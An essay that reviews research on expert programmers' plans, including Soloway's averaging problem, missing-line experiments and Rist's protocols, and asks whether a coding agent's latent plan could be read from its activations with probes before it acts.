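# Programming Plans in Expert Programmers and Coding Agents: Can an Agent's Plan Be Inspected Before It Acts?

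## What programmers' plans are, and what a plan in a coding agent could be

A programming plan is a stock solution to a common programming problem, such as adding up a list of numbers, that an experienced programmer remembers and reuses. Cognitive scientists began to describe such plans in the early 1980s. Much of the work came from Elliot Soloway's group at Yale University, which wanted to find out what expert programmers have learned beyond a programming language's grammar.

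Language models now write software too, working as coding agents that read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. A person overseeing such an agent would like to know what it will do before it acts. Whether they can know depends partly on whether the agent has anything like a plan. The older research on human programmers describes fairly exactly what a plan for a program consists of.

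### The averaging problem

Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, illustrated plans with a small exercise. The task is to write a program that reads whole numbers until someone enters 99999, then prints their average. Programmers call a stop value like 99999 a sentinel. It marks the end of the data but isn't part of it, so the program must leave it out of the average.

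Soloway began with the goals, or what the program must achieve. An average is a sum divided by a count, so the program has to sum the numbers and divide by how many there are. It also has to read the numbers and print the result. That makes at least four goals, all of which experienced programmers have met many times. To sum a stream of numbers, they set a running total to zero and ask for a value. Unless the value is the sentinel, they add it to the total and ask for another. To count the numbers, they use nearly the same loop, with a counter that goes up by one each time. Soloway gave these techniques descriptive names, which he admitted were awkward. He called the summing technique the "sentinel-controlled running-total loop plan".

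If a programmer wrote the two loops one after the other, the program would fail, because the numbers pass through only once and the summing loop would leave nothing to count. The programmer therefore has to merge the two loops into one that updates both the total and the counter. The division comes after the loop. If the user enters 99999 straight away, the count is zero and dividing by it would crash the program, so an expert puts a test around the division. Soloway called this the skip-guard plan.

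Soloway wrote the program in Pascal. In Python, a language more common today, it could look like this:

```
total = 0
count = 0
number = int(input())
while number != 99999:
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    number = int(input())
if count > 0:
    print(total / count)
else:
    print("No numbers to average")
```

Suppose the user enters 4, 8 and 99999. The first pass through the loop brings the total to 4 and the count to 1, and the second brings them to 12 and 2. Then the program reads the sentinel, 99999, so the loop ends and the program prints 6.0. If 99999 comes first, the loop never runs and the program prints the message instead. *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)* (Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, 1983) explains why the line that reads a number appears twice. The read before the loop lets the program test the first value before adding it to the total,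 and the read at the bottom of the loop supplies the next value for the same test.

Plan composition means combining several plans into one program, and even these eleven lines involve a good deal of it. Merging interleaves the lines of two plans, as with the total and the counter. Abutment puts one plan after another, as with the loop and the guarded division that follows it. Nesting puts one plan inside another, as with the print statement inside the guard. Soloway also listed tailoring, which means altering a stock plan that does not quite fit.

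Merging plans causes the most trouble. In a variant of the exercise, the numbers are daily rainfall and the program must reject negative values. One student wrote a loop that prompts again until the value is zero or more, but put it before the main loop, where it checks only the first value. Soloway printed a corrected version with the check inside the main loop, but it still has a bug. If a user enters a negative value and then enters 99999 when prompted for a new one, the inner loop accepts 99999 as rainfall and the next line adds it to the total. Every plan in that program is sensible, and so is the decision to merge them, but the two loops interact incorrectly on one unusual input. A reviewer who saw only a description of the plans would probably have approved the program.

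### What a plan contains

Plans are more abstract than code. Soloway described a second problem that looks unrelated to averages. The program reads letters until a "#" appears, then prints T if every letter was a T, and F if any letter was an F. The solution has almost the same structure as the one for averages. A sentinel again ends the loop, a true-or-false flag replaces the running total, and the program again has to guard the output in case there was no input. Someone who knows the plans can see the resemblance, while a beginner sees two separate problems.

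A plan is also smaller and looser than an algorithm. *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) describes algorithms as compositions of plans. Mergesort, a standard method for sorting a list, combines plans for splitting a sequence in two, sorting pairs, merging sorted lists, and recursion on a binary tree, in which a procedure calls itself on each half of its problem. Most programmers would recognize all four plans, but they wouldn't call recursion on a binary tree an algorithm. The paper defines a plan as a technique for carrying out an intention, which it calls a goal. In this account, programmers write a program by replacing goals with smaller goals until only code remains, and they understand a program by reversing that process.

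The researchers wrote plans down as frames, a notation borrowed from artificial intelligence. A frame is a record with named slots, each of which takes a value. *Expert Programming Knowledge* (Détienne, 1990) describes the frame for a counter variable, which appears below beside the values that the averaging program gives it.

| Slot | Counter variable plan | In the averaging program |
|---|---|---|
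| Description | Counts occurrences of an action | Counts the numbers read |
| Initialization | Counter := 0 | count = 0 |
| Update | Counter := Counter + 1 | count = count + 1 |
| Type | Integer | Integer |
| Context | Iteration | The while loop |

The slots hold typical values as well as permitted ones. A programmer who reads "count = 0" near the top of a program and recognizes a counter can expect a loop further down, containing a line that adds one to the count. The lines of a plan need not be next to each other. The counter's starting value, its update and its use in the division are in three different places, with parts of other plans between them. Letovsky and Soloway call a plan delocalized when its parts are far apart.

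Some plans describe the job of a single variable, as the counter plan does. Others govern the flow of the program and use the variable plans. For example, the frame for a running-total loop has slots for the variable that holds the latest number, for the total and, optionally, for a counter. More specific versions of the loop stop when the total reaches a limit, when the counter reaches a limit, or when a particular new value comes in, as in the averaging program.

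Besides plans, experts know conventions for writing plans down and putting them together, which *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) calls rules of programming discourse. One is that a variable's name should reflect its function. If "count" and "total" swapped names in the averaging program, a computer would run it just as well, but a human reader would find it much harder to understand.

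### Why experts report their plans badly

The early papers called this knowledge tacit because experts often use it without being aware of it. Soloway and Ehrlich (1982), in *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, therefore saw little point in asking programmers whether they use a running-total loop plan, since they might not notice using one. They used indirect tests instead, such as deleting a line from a program and watching how people filled the gap.

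Tacit knowledge can still be accessible. Soloway expected readers of the 1986 article to recognize most of the plans at once, as things they had been doing all along. The difficulty is with free recall, when an expert has to produce the knowledge unprompted. Feldon (2007), in *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy*, concluded that experts' free recall of their own strategies introduces errors and omissions into teaching materials. Structured interviewing techniques gave better results. This evidence concerns teaching and isn't specific to programmers, but it fits what the Yale group assumed.

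The parts of a plan that come most automatically are the easiest to leave out, and some of them are safety checks. Asked for a plan for the averaging problem, a good programmer might answer, "I'll read the numbers in a loop, add them up and divide by how many there are." The answer is honest, but it leaves out the guard against division by zero. The programmer may be so used to guarding divisions that it did not seem worth mentioning, or may have forgotten that the input could be empty, and the listener cannot tell which.

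### Coding agents and their activations

A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that carries out the model's commands. At each step, the model writes text, usually including a command such as "run the tests", and the software executes the command and returns the output. The trajectory is the full record of a run, consisting of the opening instructions followed by the model's text and the output from each step. The model takes the trajectory so far as its input at every step.

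Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 trajectories from two medium-sized models working on problems in real software projects. The median run lasted 52 steps and changed the code only twice. The agents spent the other steps on activities such as searching, reasoning and running tests. So an overseer who could read a plan early would often have time to act on it.

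Cognitive scientists could only infer tacit plans from what people did, but researchers can record a model's computation directly if its weights are available. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token a series of layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers usually look at the residual stream, a list of numbers (a vector) that every layer reads and adds to. A layer that receives the vector *h* computes an update *u* and passes on *h* + *u*. In both of the models that Silva and colleagues studied, the vector has 2,048 entries for each token, none of them labeled.

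One way to find out what they carry is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations contain information about whether the current code passes its tests. The researcher saves activation vectors from many runs, runs the tests to label each vector "pass" or "fail", and fits a simple classifier to the labelled set. The classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

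p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *h* is the activation vector, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The researcher then tests the probe on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Silva and colleagues also refitted their probes to randomly shuffled labels, and performance fell to chance, as expected if the original probes had detected a real pattern in the activations.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two moments when the code passes, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three moments when it fails. The passing moment has the higher score in five of the six possible pass-fail pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

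Accuracy can be misleading here. On one of the benchmarks that Silva and colleagues used, the code was free of syntax errors more than 92% of the time, so a probe that always predicted "no errors" would have that same accuracy but an AUC of 0.5. Even a high AUC only describes how well a probe ranks cases. It doesn't show how many false alarms an overseer would get at a given threshold.

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to label. Researchers can get around this limit by looking for features, which are directions in the activations that each tend to respond to one concept. To find them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. They then read the passages of text where a direction is most active and try to name what those passages share. The names are interpretations,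 and a feature labelled "division by zero" may also respond to other things.

### Three meanings of "plan"

An agent's "plan" can mean a stored stock solution, which is how Soloway used the word. A model that has seen many programs can write a running-total loop on request, so its weights hold that solution in some form. They hold it whether or not the current task calls for it, which limits its use to an overseer. Almost any capable model can write code that deletes a directory, so an overseer can't tell from that ability whether the model is about to delete one.

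They can also mean a declared plan, which a person or agent puts into words before starting. An agent might write that it will read the numbers in a loop, keep a total and a count, and check for empty input before it divides. Anyone can read this plan, and it covers the task at hand. But it may leave things out, as the human programmer's answer did, or the agent may depart from it later. Still, the text stays in the trajectory and the model processes it again at each step, so writing the plan down can itself shape the agent's work.

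A model has a latent plan when it internally represents work it has not yet written and that representation influences what it then writes. Suppose that while the model is writing the loop, its activations already represent the guard that will follow, and that this is part of the reason the guard appears. The model then has a latent plan for the guard, even if the agent never mentioned one. Another model might not represent the guard until it reaches the division, where a guard is simply the likely next piece of code. Both models would produce the same program, but an overseer reading their activations during the loop could learn about the guard only from the first.

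### Evidence for a latent plan

The weakest evidence of a plan is that someone can predict from the activations how the work will turn out. Silva and colleagues trained probes on activations from one step to predict later outcomes, such as whether the code would pass its tests. The predictions were better than chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead. But an outcome can be predictable without any plan. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream also carries information about the task and the conversation so far. A probe that picked up only the task's difficulty would still predict success better than chance.

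An agent can also reach the same outcome in different ways. For example, instead of keeping a running total, it could store all the numbers in a list and calculate the average at the end. Soloway raised this alternative as a choice that a full explanation of the program should account for. Both versions print the same average and pass the same tests, so even a very good probe for test results need not distinguish them.

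Reading the plan's content from the activations would be stronger evidence. In the example, someone would have to predict from the activations, before the model has written either version, whether it will use a list or a running total. The prediction must also be more accurate than what a careful person could guess from the trajectory alone. If the agent has just written "I'll store the numbers in a list", a probe that detects a list adds nothing to the declared plan.

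An accurate reading of a model's activations can still mislead, because the model may represent something that its later output does not depend on. The word "list" in the user's request could leave a trace in the activations while something else determines which version the model writes. To rule this out, researchers have to change the representation from "list" to "running total" while the model is running and see what it writes. If it writes a working program with a running total, the representation was functioning as a plan, but if it writes broken code, the change may only have damaged the model. Silva and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment, and they say their probes do not establish that the agent uses the information when it acts.

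## Tests that disrupt the familiar structure of code

Psychologists could change the program a programmer was reading, but they couldn't directly change the plans in the programmer's head. If experts read code by recognizing plans, then code that breaks the usual patterns should hurt their performance more than it hurts beginners', since beginners haven't learned the patterns yet. Soloway and Ehrlich tested this prediction in two studies published in 1984.

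### Filling in a missing line

The first study gave novice and advanced programmers short Pascal programs with a line missing. The programmers had to write the line they thought best completed each program, and nobody told them what the program was for.

Each program came in a plan-like version, which combined its plans in the usual way, and an unplan-like version, which broke one or more of the conventions called rules of discourse. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge Restructuring and the Development of Expertise in Computer Programming*, notes that both versions always ran and that most pairs computed the same values. Several earlier experimenters had shuffled a program's lines, which leaves no meaningful program to understand.

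One of the pairs computes an average and stops at 99999, as in Soloway's exercise. Translated from Pascal into Python, the plan-like version looks like this:

```
total = 0
count = 0                 # the missing line
number = None
while number != 99999:
    number = int(input())
    if number != 99999:
        total = total + number
        count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

And this is the unplan-like version:

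```
total = -99999
count = -1                # the missing line
number = None
while number != 99999:
    number = int(input())
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

The second program works, although it looks broken. Its loop has no test to keep the sentinel out, so it adds 99999 to the total and counts it as one of the numbers. The strange starting values, −99999 for the total and −1 for the count, cancel both mistakes. If the user enters 4, 8 and 99999, the total goes from −99999 to −99995, −99987 and then 12. The count goes from −1 to 2, and the program prints 6.0, the correct average. The program breaks the rule "don't do double duty in a non-obvious way", because each starting value both sets up a variable and corrects for a bug further down.

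If the line that sets the count is removed, someone who traces the loop will see that the count has to start at −1. But someone who recognizes an averaging program and goes by habit will write "count = 0", and the program will print 4.0.

According to Détienne, experts tended to give the conventional answer in the unplan-like programs, where it was wrong. Across both versions, experts filled in 61% of the lines correctly and novices 48%. Both groups did better on the plan-like programs, but experts' scores fell more when the programs broke the conventions. Davies reports no difference between the groups on the unplan-like programs.

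The experts' larger drop in score suggests that they rely on stored plans, but they also started with higher scores. If the unplan-like programs were so hard that everyone ended up near the same low score, experts would lose more points regardless of what they knew. The kind of mistake is better evidence, because experts wrote the particular wrong line we would expect if they were filling gaps from stored plans.

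The unplan-like programs may not always have disrupted a plan. In another pair, both programs read ten letters and keep one in a variable called LeastLetter. The plan-like program keeps the letter nearest the start of the alphabet. The unplan-like program keeps the one nearest the end, so the variable has the wrong name, but the plan for searching through the letters is ordinary. In a third pair, both programs reduce any prison sentence above 99 to 99. The unplan-like one does it with a "while" loop whose body can run only once, where most programmers would write "if". These unplan-like programs break conventions for expressing a solution but leave the underlying solution alone. The study shows that experts depend on plans and conventions together, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

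The disruption doesn't always mislead experts. Soloway and Ehrlich reported an earlier test of this kind in 1982, using a program that prints ten square roots and has one line missing. The missing line is inside the loop and gives the variable N its value. The next line makes N positive if it is negative, and the line after that prints the root. The best answer is to read N from the user, which a reader has to infer from the check for negative numbers. A programmer would include that check only if N could be negative, and the obvious way for that to happen is for the user to enter a negative number.

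In the harder version, an extra line before the loop sets N to 0. This line suggests the wrong answer, because a variable that starts with an assignment usually gets its later values by assignment too, as a counter does. Novices followed that suggestion and chose to read N significantly less often than in the easy version. The more advanced programmers chose to read it about as often as before, but they were slower than the novices, although they had been faster on the easy version. Apparently only the more advanced programmers had noticed that two plans conflicted.

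The second 1984 study tested memory and used only experts. The experts saw a program three times and tried to write it down word for word, adding to or correcting their answer after the second and third showings. The two versions of each program differed only in a couple of critical lines. The experts recalled more of these lines from the plan-like versions, and recalled them earlier. Soloway and Ehrlich had predicted this from the standard finding that people asked to recall members of a category name the most typical ones first.

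Good guessing may explain part of this result. An expert who remembers only that the program computed an average can write "count = 0" without remembering that line. But the guess would have to come from a stored plan, so this doesn't weaken the theory much.

Sheer size is unlikely to explain why unplan-like code is harder. In 1983 Soloway, Ehrlich and John Black applied two existing measures of complexity to three versions of one program, two of which broke rules of discourse. The measures could have shown that those two were longer or more tangled. One was Halstead's volume, which is calculated from the number of operators and operands in the code. The other came from research on reading prose and counted propositions and levels of nesting. Neither measure distinguished the versions, although a plan analysis did. The plan analysis described what was odd about each program without scoring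 it, so it was not a fully comparable measure.

### What experts expect, remember and group together

Several researchers borrowed a design from studies of chess masters and asked programmers to recall code. Ben Shneiderman found in 1976 that experts remember programs better than novices do, but the advantage disappears when the lines are out of order. So experts don't just have better memories for lines of code.

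In 1981, Beth Adelson used recall to study which pieces of code people group together in memory. Novices grouped code by its syntax. Experts grouped pieces that served the same function, as the plan theory predicts, but they also grouped pieces that followed a similar procedure. Détienne, who favors the plan theory, concedes that grouping by procedure fits the rival view, in which experts organize programs by their control structure.

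Détienne's own experiment comes closest to observing a plan in use. She showed experienced programmers a Pascal program one instruction at a time. After each instruction, they had to say what they learned from it and what they now expected from the rest of the program. She coded their answers as 269 if-then rules, which she reduced to 47 general ones.

The rules show how little readers needed to form an expectation. An integer variable named "I" was enough to suggest a counter, and so a loop somewhere below. The line "I := 1" led readers to expect "I := I + 1". When a counter appeared together with a "while" loop, some of them guessed that the program would search through a list item by item. The psychologist Ruven Brooks had called such clues beacons, and names, starting values and comments can all serve as beacons. Readers used one or two of them to fill in the slots of the counter frame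 from the 1980s notation.

Speaking aloud at every line may have encouraged people to predict more than they normally would. But similar expectations appeared when Détienne asked experts to recall a program after debugging it. Experts recalled a counter as "I" when it was named "J". One recalled a "while" loop, which most readers had expected, where the program had a "repeat" loop. Another remembered a subprogram for creating records, which a stock-management system would normally have but this one did not.

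These slips are harmless in a memory test, but similar ones in debugging can leave errors unnoticed. Détienne found that experts had trouble seeing some errors because they strongly expected the correct value to be there and didn't check. She thought this would happen more often to people reading their own code. It is also a concern for anyone who relies on experienced reviewers to catch an agent's mistakes, because a reviewer who expects a guard around the division may "see" one that isn't there.

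When the code had no beacons, the experts resorted to running the program in their heads. In a later study, Détienne and Soloway found that experts also did this with conventional programs, typically ones that computed averages, if they suspected that two plans might interfere. The habit is sensible because merged loops easily go wrong, and it means that expert reading involves more than matching patterns.

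Most earlier studies had used a single language, usually Pascal, and had looked for plans in one program at a time. If plans are abstract, the same plan should be recognizable in programs that do different jobs and in different languages. Robertson and Yu (1987), in *An Empirical Study of Plan-Based Representations of Pascal and Fortran Code*, tested this with fifteen Pascal and fifteen Fortran programmers, most of them graduate students. Robertson and Yu wrote nine programs in each language, three for each of three plans. In the first plan, which a mail program and a calculator both followed, the program shows a menu, gets a choice, carries it out and then returns to the menu or quits. In the second, it reads lists from files, compares them and prints what they have in common, such as the customers on two mailing lists. In the third, it checks a first input, asks for more, carries out a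 transaction and prints the result, as a bank teller machine does.

The programmers first drew lines to divide each program into its major parts. In Pascal, at least 60% of them drew a line at 29 of the 36 places where the plan predicted a boundary, and in Fortran at 31 of 36. At least 60% of them drew a line at only three of the 864 other places where they could have drawn one. They used similar words to label the parts in both languages, mostly general terms such as "compare lists" or "print result".

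Then the participants sorted the programs into groups that "work the same way", and the groups largely matched the three plans. The exception was a program that ran a psychology experiment measuring reaction times, which belonged in the bank teller group. Many participants said they didn't really understand it, and several sorted it by subject matter instead of by plan, putting it with the menu programs because those also did numerical calculations.

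These results are impressive, but the tests somewhat favor the theory. The plans here outline whole programs, and "read the files, compare the lists, print the result" also describes three consecutive blocks of code. A reader who knew nothing about plans and only followed the order of execution might have divided the programs in much the same places. The list-comparing programs were also the only ones that handled non-numerical data, as Robertson and Yu noticed in the Pascal results. The averaging program would be a harder test, because the parts of its plans are mixed together line by line.

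### Objections from control flow and from BASIC

According to the main rival to the plan theory, experts first work out a program's control flow (the order in which its steps run, including loops and branches), then use it to infer what the program is for. In this account, a reader of the averaging program sees a loop with two updates inside it before seeing a sum and a count.

Nancy Pennington's 1987 study is the best evidence that experts don't store code mainly by plan. Détienne reports that after reading a short program, participants answered questions about control flow faster and more accurately than questions about the program's functions or data flow. In a memory test, they also recognized a statement faster just after seeing another from the same control structure than after seeing one that served the same function. If they stored code mainly by plan, seeing a statement with the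 same function should have helped more.

The other objection is that plans may depend on the programming language. In a study published in 1988, David Gilmore and Thomas Green highlighted the plan structure of programs for experienced Pascal and BASIC programmers, then gave them some tasks that depended on plans and some that didn't. The highlighting helped the Pascal programmers only on the plan-related tasks, as the theory would predict, but it didn't help the BASIC programmers on any task. If plans were the deep structure of the programming problem, highlighting them should have helped in both languages.

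This result seems to conflict with Robertson and Yu's finding that Pascal and Fortran programmers divided programs in nearly the same way. Perhaps the broad outline of a program carries over between languages, while the finer plans that Soloway described are partly habits of Pascal. This is only a guess, because no one ran both kinds of test on the same people. Gilmore and Green left open the possibility that BASIC programmers have different plans.

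Détienne replied to the control-flow camp that the two views are compatible. Programmers can have schemas (her other word for plans) for loops and branches as well as for sums and counts. Which kind they use depends on the language and what they are trying to do. Pennington's own results give her some support. Cobol programmers did better than Fortran programmers on questions about data flow. After modifying the program, participants also understood more about its functions and data, apparently at the expense of control flow. Green had also suggested that languages differ in how plainly each statement reveals its purpose. A BASIC programmer who gets few such clues would have more reason to trace the program step by step.

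This reply is reasonable, but if both a running total and a bare loop count as schemas, almost any result about expert readers will fit schema theory. Davies similarly warned in the thesis that the concept could become too vague to predict anything unless its defenders explained how people acquire and use schemas. The useful part of Détienne's answer is the testable claim that the reader's task changes which structure comes first. Pennington had already tested this claim and found that the task did have this effect.

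So the human evidence supports a narrower claim than the original. Experts know many stock solutions and use them to predict code they haven't seen yet. Relying on these solutions sometimes makes them misremember what they have read. They also trace execution, probably early on and certainly when the code doesn't match a stock solution they know.

### Misleading names and scrambled code in language models

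Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, with the advantage that a computer can disrupt hundreds of programs automatically. They usually rename the variables and functions, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged, or rearrange the control flow.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. The task was to predict the exact output of a short Python or JavaScript function for a given input. Some versions had meaningless names, and some had names that suggested the wrong purpose. Others had "flattened" control flow. Flattening can, for example, split a function into numbered steps and put them inside one loop, with an extra variable that records which step runs next. The function still gives the same answer, but its original order is hard to see.

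The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the two strongest models and for the students.

| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
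| Most experienced | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

The changes from left to right are more informative than the levels. The levels aren't directly comparable because the model scores average over 21 prompt styles, some of which left the model hardly any room to reason. Removing the names barely changed these two models' scores, but false names lowered each score by 11 or 12 points. For the DeepSeek model, most of the drop was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%.

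The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, which looks like the opposite of what Soloway and Ehrlich found. I wouldn't give this result much weight, because these "experts" were a few undergraduates who rated their own experience.

They also had a different task. A reader with a concrete input can trace the code line by line and ignore the names, but filling a gap requires forming an idea of what the code is for.

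Le and colleagues also asked whether models and students found the same functions hard. For the four models trained to reason step by step before answering, accuracy on each function correlated with the students' accuracy at between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, the correlation was close to zero. One of the four reasoning models got only about 5% of its answers right. Finding the same functions hard is a fairly weak kind of similarity, because a function with many steps to track is hard for anyone who traces it, by whatever method.

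The researchers had expected misleading names to make the models confidently wrong, as a misleading beacon can do to a person. On a larger set of 50 problems, they compared the models' confidence in wrong answers under misleading and meaningless names. Confidence was lower with misleading names on 26 problems and higher on 24, so misleading names had no consistent effect.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at names, using a method they called Face/Off. They replaced the names in each program with either neutral placeholders such as "var0" and "func1" or names from an unrelated program, and changed nothing else. Comparing a model's results on the two versions shows whether it struggles because helpful names are gone or because it follows misleading ones.

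In one test, a model had to choose between the correct description of a piece of code and a description of the program that had supplied the false names. With the original names, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time, and placeholders made no difference. With false names, its accuracy fell to 76.1%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, barely better than guessing. When the models wrote their own summaries, the false names shifted the wording toward the other program's description, though the summaries stayed closer to the correct one. Neither the prompts nor the extra training that Shen and colleagues tried eliminated the problem.

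They also found a case where names hardly mattered. They asked three models for the types of 317 variables, such as number or list, choosing variables whose type a reader could work out from the surrounding code. Changing the variable's name changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and sometimes raised it. This was a gentler test, since they changed only one name per program, but it suggests that the models rely on names mostly when the rest of the code doesn't provide the answer.

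These results are limited evidence about today's coding agents. Le and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the main models in the Face/Off tests date from 2024. Much stronger models now do most agent work, and they may well be harder to mislead.

Of the Face/Off tests, code completion is the closest to Soloway and Ehrlich's missing-line test. The model got the first part of a function, without any description of its purpose, and had to write the rest. The researchers then ran the finished function against a set of tests. The table shows the percentage that passed.

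| | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Again, the models performed well without names but badly with false ones. Their mistake is more forgivable than the experts' "count = 0", though. The experts could read the rest of the averaging program, which allowed only one correct starting value. Half a function can often be continued in several sensible ways, and its name is then evidence of which one the author wanted.

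The drop shows that the models rely on naming conventions when they write code, as programmers do when they read it, but not that the models had a plan before they started writing. Suppose a half-written function computes an average but uses names from a program that finds the largest number, and the model continues it with a comparison. The model may already have represented the whole routine for finding a maximum, or it may have written a comparison only because one is likely to follow a name like "largest". The experts' results don't show a prior plan either, because a person can write "count = 0" in the middle of someone else's program just by knowing what usually goes there.

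## Records of programmers composing code

Finished code rarely shows the order in which someone wrote it. One programmer might type the averaging program from top to bottom because they know it by heart. Another might start in the middle with "total = total + number" and then work out what else that line needs. Both would end up with the same eleven lines, but only the first would have had the whole program in mind at the start. Researchers have to watch people write code to tell these two cases apart.

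### Recording speech and edits

In most of these studies, programmers think aloud as they work, and the researchers match their speech to each change in the code. Psychologists call this record a protocol. The researchers then label each remark and piece of code with its plan and its role in that plan. Robert Rist, who began this work at Yale in the 1980s, used three labels: input, calculation and output. In a running total, "total = 0" is input, "total = total + number" is calculation, and printing the total is output. If the labels appear in that order, the programmer wrote the plan forward.

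*Investigating Expert and Novice Programming Differences on Problems of Varying Complexity* (Vorobeva, Carim Bacor and Kelly, 2024) also separates what people said from what they typed. A goal was an intention spoken aloud, such as "I need to initialize variables for the sum and count", and a step was Python code on the screen. Some steps came right after their goals, others came much later, and some had no spoken goal at all, even though the participants had agreed to talk constantly.

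Think-aloud studies are slow, which keeps their samples small. Most of those described here had ten participants or fewer in each group. The labels also depend on judgment. In the 2024 study, a single researcher labeled all the transcripts for each problem, and a second person might have labeled them differently.

Experts tend not to mention their tacit knowledge when they think aloud, and talking may change how they work. Davies adds that people tend to straighten things out when they describe them, so a verbal protocol can make the work look more orderly than it was. Davies therefore recorded keystrokes instead. Keystrokes show exactly when a programmer typed a line, but the programmer may have thought of it long before.

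### Writing forward and writing backward

In Rist's model, every plan has a focal line, which carries out the plan's main task. In a running total, the focal line is "total = total + number". The supporting lines give the total a starting value and use the result. The averaging program has three focal lines, because it also adds one to the count and divides the total by the count.

According to the model, a programmer picks one goal and searches memory for a plan that achieves it. If the search succeeds, the programmer writes the parts of the plan in the order they will appear in the program. Rist called this plan retrieval. If the search fails, the programmer has to create a plan, starting with the smallest piece of code that achieves the goal and adding whatever that piece turns out to need. The table shows both orders for a running total, without the loop, which belongs to another plan.

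| Order of writing | Plan retrieval | Plan creation |
|---|---|---|
| First | total = 0 | + number |
| Second | total = total + number | total = total + number |
| Third | print(total) | total = 0 |
| Fourth | | print(total) |

One of Rist's protocols, which Davies reprints, follows the right-hand column quite closely. A student writing a rainfall program began with "+ rain" but couldn't decide what to add it to. The student said, "Sum will be a problem, I'll come back to it later", and turned to other parts of the program. On returning, the student wrote the whole focal line, "rainsum := rainsum + rain", and only then set rainsum to zero.

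The programmer then combines finished plans into larger ones until the program is complete. Rist claimed that the overall structure of a program built this way becomes apparent only at the end. But the programmer may remember a plan that works, and can then write it forward the next time they need it. The model therefore predicts that a programmer will write a plan in a different order once they have learned it.

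### Students learning their first plans

Rist (1986) tested this prediction in *Focus and Learning in Program Design* by using matched pairs of problems that need the same plans but have different stories. Eight students in an introductory Pascal course at Yale began the study and seven finished it. They wrote 30 programs between them, which gave Rist about 50 hours of protocol to analyze.

The first problem in one of the pairs was about an electricity bill. The company charges 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 350 kilowatt-hours, 5 cents for the next 275, and less after that. The matching problem, given two weeks later, was about welfare payments, where the extra benefit gets smaller with each additional child.

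A customer who reaches the second rate still owes the first rate on the first 350 kilowatt-hours. Rist identified six stages in how students dealt with this difficulty. The table gives the code for the second rate at each stage and the bill it would produce for 400 kilowatt-hours.

| Stage | Code for the second rate | Bill for 400 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kwh × 0.05 | $20.00 |
| 2 | kwh × 0.05 + kwh × 0.09 | $56.00 |
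| 3 | (kwh − 350) × 0.05 + kwh × 0.09 | $38.50 |
| 4 and 5 | (kwh − 350) × 0.05 + 350 × 0.09 | $34.00 |
| 6 | 350 × 0.09 + (kwh − 350) × 0.05 | $34.00 |

In the third stage, the student realizes that the 5-cent rate applies only above 350 but doesn't apply the same reasoning to the 9-cent rate, because their attention is still on the new charge. Students at the fourth stage reach the correct formula with a lot of effort, and students at the fifth write it straight down. Both put the new charge first because their thinking started there, so this is one of the few cases where a reader can tell from a finished line of code how someone arrived at it. The formula follows the order of the bill only in the sixth stage.

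The loop gave the students more trouble. Some wrote the line that reads a number, then noticed that it had to repeat and put a loop around it. They didn't think about the stop value, 99999, until they ran the program and found that it had been added to the total. One repair was to subtract 99999 from the total and 1 from the count, either after the loop or in the starting values. The strange averaging program in Soloway and Ehrlich's missing-line test makes this repair in the starting values. The students found the usual expert solution, with one read before the loop and another at the bottom of it, extremely difficult. It uses two pieces of code to achieve one goal, and they expected each goal to need only one.

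Rist remarked that the only difference between extending a design and fixing a bug is when the programmer finds the problem. This matters for inspection because, if someone had asked these students for their plans before they ran anything, the students wouldn't have mentioned keeping 99999 out of the total. They hadn't thought of it yet.

On the welfare problem, the students applied the plans for choosing a rate and adding up the charges without apparent effort, as the model predicts. Retrieving plans also led to a new kind of mistake. Four of the seven students wrote a case for mothers with no children, because their plan had a slot for each category and they filled every slot without asking whether the category could exist.

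These results come from very few students, and they differed a lot. One wrote the final version of the formula on the first problem, while another started from the first stage on both problems. No student went through all six stages, so Rist combined several students' partial sequences into one. The students also attended classes between the two problems, which may explain some of the improvement.

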